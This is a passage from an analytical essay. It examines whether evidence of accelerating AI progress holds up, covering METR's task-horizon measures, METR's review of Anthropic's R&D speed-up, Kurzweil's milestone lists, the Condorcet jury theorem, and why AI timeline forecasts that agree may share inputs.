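| 50% success | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The same four percentages imply that the task length at 50% success grew at close to METR's rate, while the length at 80% grew very slowly. Success rose more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, so the curve of success against task length became flatter, and a flatter curve reaches 80% only at a much shorter length than 50%. Naam's conclusion about 80% may well be right, but someone looking only at 50% could have used the same data to argue that real work confirms METR's trend.

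Neither rate is precise. The curve passes exactly through two points, with no others to test its shape, and the 80% horizons are far below two hours, where the data begin. The October value happens to equal Naam's, but his includes the upward adjustment and would be lower without it.

The tasks may also have changed. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports OpenAI's warning that its staff might have given models a different mix of work as the models improved. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring requests and 25% of coding requests, and never improve. If monitoring rises from half of all requests to 70%, overall success rises from 52% to 63%. Conversely, if researchers respond to better agents by giving them harder problems of the same length, the success rate will understate the improvement. A benchmark avoids this problem because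 its tasks stay the same, but for the same reason they can stop matching the work people need done.

Google has published such data for only one period, which isn't enough to measure growth. The company data give good reason to think that METR's hours overstate what agents can do in real research, but they don't yet settle whether the real horizons grow more slowly.

### METR's review of Anthropic

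METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic's pace doubled. This seems to separately confirm that progress is speeding up, since METR used Anthropic's data and interviews with about 15 Anthropic staff rather than METR's own tasks.

The estimate rests mainly on the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. Scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Like the ECI and METR's horizons, the AECI consists of well-specified tasks with easily checked answers. METR listed this among the reasons why it might have overestimated the acceleration. If progress has been faster on checkable tasks than on others, all three measures will reflect that faster progress, and comparing them won't show that other work has lagged behind.

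The estimate depends more on the choice of analysis than its confidence interval implies. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two explanations for the drop. Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look faster. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, so the comparison would understate its real progress.

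Anthropic was also catching up. Suppose the industry's best models gain 14 points in a year, while one company goes from 5 points behind them to 3 points ahead. That company has gained 22 points, or 1.6 times as much as the frontier, even though the frontier moved no faster than before. Naam thinks catching up explains much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record. OpenAI's internal index gives him some support, since it rises 16.4 points a year, only 17% faster than Epoch's 14. But Epoch's rate already includes the faster progress since 2024, so the comparison can't rule out an acceleration at OpenAI over a longer period.

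METR also had evidence from Anthropic staff, which it considered consistent with a doubling of the company's speed. The Decoder describes a March 2026 survey of 130 employees in which the median answer was that Claude Mythos Preview raised their output fourfold. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, employees who used the best internal model estimated their own gain at about twelvefold on average. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. A person who writes code twelve times as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish. And if answers of both four and twelve are consistent with a company moving twice as fast, the survey was not a severe test of that figure.

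The result has some protection against wishful thinking because METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Birge's physicists stopped looking for faults when they reached the value they expected, whereas METR's result was well away from what its team expected. However, Anthropic's researchers chose the benchmarks in the index, and they did expect AI to speed up their work.

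People who accept the faster rate can still disagree about its cause. METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, but Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of it. Both findings can be partly right. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but a company can spend more on staff, data and experiments without increasing its training compute any faster.

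METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic removed from the published review had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the removals made the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining the speed-up would help others go faster too. The missing evidence would not necessarily support a lower figure. NDTV reports that METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration.

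Some of the uncertainty should shrink without any further disclosure. METR's 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic published earlier because METR included models Anthropic had not yet released, as Infobae explains. Three of them finished training between July and October 2026. If Anthropic releases these models, other organisations can test them on benchmarks Anthropic did not choose and see whether they are as far above the old trend as the internal scores imply.

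## Whether forecasts that agree count as separate evidence

Nobody can check a forecast until its date arrives, so people often judge forecasts by whether they agree with one another. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil used such agreement to support his "law of accelerating returns", which holds that biological evolution and technology both keep speeding up.

### Fifteen lists on one line

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) plotted major events from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. The horizontal axis showed how many years ago each event happened, and the vertical axis showed the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The points lay close to a straight line. Kurzweil had chosen the events himself, but he wrote that the line did not depend on his choice. As evidence, he plotted fifteen lists from different sources, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, the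 Encyclopaedia Britannica and the American Museum of Natural History. These followed much the same line. He mentioned that the lists overlapped and treated the scatter between them as noise.

The physicist Theodore Modis did most of the work of collecting the lists. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he explains that he began with twenty events from a brainstorming session, but critics thought the choice might be biased. He then searched for other people's lists and ended up with thirteen lists containing 302 dates. The biochemist Paul Boyer gave him a list without dates, so Modis supplied them. The thirteenth list was Modis's own. He added it partly because, of the other twelve, only Sagan's covered the twentieth century, and Sagan had compressed the history of the universe into a single calendar year, which blurred the timing of recent events. The recent end of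 the line therefore depended heavily on Modis's own choices.

In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) objected to how Kurzweil's book counted its sources. The other twelve lists had strongly influenced both Boyer's dates and Modis's own list. Another list came from a class assignment a biology professor had posted online. Kurzweil's fifteenth list was an average of thirteen of the others, so it added no new evidence. Kurzweil therefore clearly had fewer than fifteen independent lists.

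### How a habit can produce a straight line

A dozen lists by other people might still seem like plenty. But *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), a blog post, shows that they could all follow the same line because of how people choose events. A list that covers billions of years and also reaches the present has to give recent times more space, and a logarithmic timeline is a common way to do that. Suppose someone picks one event for each power of ten:

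| Years ago | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years until the next event | 9,000 | 900 | 90 | |

Each gap is 90% of the event's age, so the points fall exactly on a straight line in Kurzweil's plot. Any events spaced evenly on a logarithmic timeline would form a straight line, because a constant ratio between successive ages makes each gap proportional to the event's age. The pattern would also look the same if the chart were drawn in any other year. The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* says Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the chart in 1800 and concluded that the great change was happening then.

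The line would therefore probably have appeared whether or not change had accelerated, so it was not a severe test of acceleration, though change may still have accelerated. In Kurzweil's defence, *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* cites Alexander Panov, who reached very similar conclusions from different sources. Using different sources protects against copying, but Panov could still have shared the other list-makers' preference for recent events. Modis's method of merging the lists made the pattern even more regular. He sorted the dates into periods that grew longer further back in time, chosen so that each contained one cluster of events. The resulting 28 "canonical milestones" were bound to be spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale.

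Kurzweil predicted that a "singularity", when technological change becomes so fast that it transforms human life, would come in about 2045. In Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005), Kevin Drum extended the line on Kurzweil's plot to 2005 and found that the singularity should already be imminent. Kurzweil replied that nobody can validly extend a plot with two logarithmic axes. He was right, but his objection also means that the fifteen lists can't support a date. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, the 2045 date comes largely from extrapolating computer hardware, so the faults in the lists do not refute it.

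Modis had fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to his milestones. The exponential predicted new ones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and twenty years later he reported in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update* that none had appeared. But nobody had said beforehand what would count as a milestone, so an optimist could nominate the smartphone or deep learning. The S-curve, which relies on the same chosen events, put the next one in about 2033. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026), he is still fitting such a curve to milestones from fire to AI. His other S-curves have not always been accurate. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012), he thought that internet use had reached its ceiling in the United States, at 72% of the population, and would not rise much above 67% in the European Union. Both figures have since passed 90%.

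### The jury theorem

Treating agreement among many people as good evidence has a mathematical basis. In 1785 the French philosopher Condorcet considered a group voting on a question with two possible answers. If the voters are independent and each has the same probability, above one half, of being right, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter. As the group grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1.

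If each voter independently has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of three will be right 65% of the time. That is the chance that all three are right (0.6³ = 0.216) plus the chance that exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432). With eleven voters the figure is 75%, and with 101 it is 98%.

Copying can quickly remove this advantage. If five of the eleven voters copy a sixth, those six votes are always the same and form a majority, so the other five votes never change the result. The group is then right only when the person they copy is right, which is 60% of the time.

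Voters who never speak to one another can have a similar problem if they read the same evidence. Suppose they all read one report, which points to the right answer 70% of the time. Each voter interprets it separately and follows it with probability 0.75. A single voter is still right 60% of the time (0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25), but larger groups gain much less:

| Voters | Majority right if independent | Majority right with one shared report |
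|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 64% |
| 11 | 75% | 69% |
| 101 | 98% | 70% |

A large group almost always follows the report, so the group is right about as often as the report. The majority is about three-quarters of the voters whether the report is right or misleading, so its size does not indicate which. Condorcet's result also works in reverse. If voters are independent but each is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

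### Four sources of forecasts

Forecasters of AI are in a similar position, because they can read the same research and one another's predictions. People discussing AI in 2026 often cite four sources. The AI Futures Project publishes forecasts by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Its latest results are in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The website Metaculus combines its users' predictions. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, in October 2023.

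| Source | What has to happen | Median date | Condition | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI: one system passes a Turing test, does well on language and mathematics tests and learns a video game | August 2028 | None | Judgment of about 1,800 users |
| AI Futures Project (Kokotajlo) | AI has transformative effects on the world | About 2031 | None | Task lengths measured in METR's way, a model of AI speeding up research, and judgment |
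| Metaculus, July 2026 | "General" AI: one system passes a harder Turing test, does well on exams and programming problems and assembles a model car | October 2032 | None | Judgment of about 1,900 users |
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 | Science continues without major disruption | Judgment of researchers |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AI is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 (superforecasters), 2050 (experts) | It happens before 2100 | Judgment of the panel |

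In a Turing test, judges try to tell whether they are talking to a machine or a person. The date for Kokotajlo is an estimate based on his probabilities of 28% for before January 2029, 35% for the four years after that, and 24% for 2037 or later.

The dates in the table run from 2028 to 2050, so anyone who claims that these forecasts converge must show that they do. Part of the spread comes from definitions. AI Impacts also asked when machines could carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was more than 60 years later than the one for doing every task, although the two questions sound almost the same. That gap, within one survey, is nearly three times the range in the table.

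Matching dates can mislead too. AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute both report 2047, but AI Impacts' definition includes physical work and the Institute's mostly does not. The Institute's date also assumes that this kind of AI will exist before 2100, to which its panel gives a median probability of 80%. A forecaster who held both median expert views would therefore give it only about a 40% chance of arriving by 2050.

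### What the forecasts share

The AI Futures Project's dates and its doubling time both depend on METR's way of measuring AI. The other sources rely on human judgment, so it is harder to tell what influenced them. Metaculus users can see the site's combined forecast and read the AI Futures Project's work before making their own predictions. Members of the Institute's panel could have read both by April 2026. Some of them probably took METR's trend into account, but their median date doesn't show how many did or how much weight they gave it.

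AI Impacts' survey is the only one of the four that can't depend on METR's trend, because METR announced the trend 17 months after the fieldwork. But its respondents shared other evidence. Their median date moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 a year later, and OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. Thousands of researchers who changed their minds after the same event don't each provide a separate reason to expect AI sooner.

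Shared inputs can also make quite different models give similar dates. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, using six comparisons with biology. They ranged from a human childhood, at 10²⁴ operations, to the whole of evolution, at 10⁴¹. She converted all six into dates using the same projections of spending, hardware and algorithms, and her combined median was 2052. Scott Alexander, who reviewed her work, found that even with slower growth in spending and slower progress in algorithms, four of the six comparisons, each used alone, gave medians between 2030 and 2070.

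The dates are much closer together than the requirements because the projections assume exponential growth. If available computation rises tenfold every three years, a requirement a thousand times larger delays the date by only nine years. Agreement to within a few decades is therefore weak evidence that any of the biological comparisons is right. Epoch AI later estimated the requirement differently, from how well language models imitate human text, and got a median date of 2033. Like the earlier forecast, it relied on projections of future spending, hardware and algorithms, so errors in those projections could affect both.

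### Deferring to other forecasters

Forecasters who learn that well-informed people disagree with them have a good reason to move towards those people's views. But if everyone does this and publishes only their adjusted forecasts, the forecasts will agree more closely even though nobody has found new evidence.

Suppose five forecasters give probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% that some kind of AI will exist by 2035. Each then moves halfway to the group's average of 30%:

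| Round | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own views | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| After one adjustment | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| After two | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| After three | 27.5% | 30% | 32.5% |

The range shrinks from 40 percentage points to 5, but the average is no better supported than before. Someone who saw only the last row might take it for a strong consensus. The average can also move if people give extra weight to a famous forecaster, and others may then defer to those people.

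Some forecasters therefore report their own view separately from their view after deferring to others. One of them gives a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. The forecaster kept these figures close to their own view to avoid starting a cascade. Deferring to others gives a somewhat wider range and a later median. The forecaster admits that the separation is never complete, because even the personal view came from conversations with many other people.

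*AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress from the AI Futures Project, shows why readers shouldn't treat each author of a forecast as separate evidence for it. When the team began writing, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median. By the time they published, his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, but changing the date would have meant rewriting a nearly finished draft. The team had also decided that the scenario should represent Kokotajlo's view instead of a compromise. The other authors found 2027 plausible enough to help, which is much weaker agreement than reaching that date themselves.

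Collections of forecasts can also hide disagreement because the people who compile them usually begin with well-known forecasters, and sceptics less often publish a date. Superforecasters also disagree with one another. In general, they expect advanced AI later than many AI specialists do, but Samotsvety, a group that includes many superforecasters, has given earlier dates than the specialists.

### Why pooling can still help

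None of this means that people should ignore combined forecasts. The average of several forecasts has a mathematical advantage that does not require independence:

squared error of the average = average squared error − spread

The spread here is the average squared distance of the forecasts from their average. Suppose three people predict 2030, 2032 and 2046, and the event happens in 2035. Their errors are 5, 3 and 11 years, so the average squared error is about 51.7. The average forecast is 2036, and the spread is about 50.7. Subtracting the spread from the average squared error gives 1, which is the squared error of the average forecast, so that forecast is one year out.

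If all three had predicted dates ten years later, the average would be 2046 and the error 11 years. The squared errors of the three forecasts would then average about 172, compared with a squared error of 121 for the average forecast. By this measure, averaging still beats the typical forecaster, though two of the three would have been closer than the average. Averaging cancels the differences between the forecasts but leaves the error they share. The more closely forecasts agree, the less averaging improves on them, and it gains nothing if they all give the same date.

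Correlated errors reduce this benefit but don't remove it. Similarly, averaging the five scales still gave a better estimate of the weight than using one scale, even though their errors were correlated.

Forecasters may also share an input because it is the best one available. Suppose a forecast based on good data is typically off by three years and an independent guess by ten. A simple average of the two is typically off by about 5.2 years, worse than the good forecast alone. The best weighted average gives the guess only about 8% of the weight and reduces the typical error to 2.9 years. A forecaster who ignored METR's data just to be independent would probably do worse.

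A planner who needs one estimate can reasonably use a pooled forecast, as long as the forecasts in it are about the same event. But the pool does not confirm METR's trend if the forecasters based their dates on that trend.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

The main forecasts in the table can't be scored yet, but the same groups have made shorter-term predictions whose results are known. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported results at that standard in July 2025. Averaging the two groups' forecasts would have given about 5%, so pooling would not have done much to correct an error that both groups shared. In 2026 the Institute said recent benchmark results suggested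 that its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

Researchers in AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, also predicted dates that were too late for some tasks. They expected AI to write a high-school history essay that would earn a high grade by about 2026, but language models could probably do it by 2023.

The AI Futures Project has erred in the opposite direction, predicting progress that was too fast. By its own count, measured progress in 2025 was at about 65% of the pace that *AI 2027* described, which is fairly good for such a detailed scenario. Kokotajlo's median for transformative AI moved from 2027 to about 2031.

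These results don't justify moving every date in the table earlier or later. The experts and superforecasters underestimated the speed of progress mainly on exams and benchmarks, where work can be checked with a program or an answer key. Kokotajlo's forecast and the Institute's panel are about AI that can do a much wider range of work, and no forecast of that kind has yet come true.
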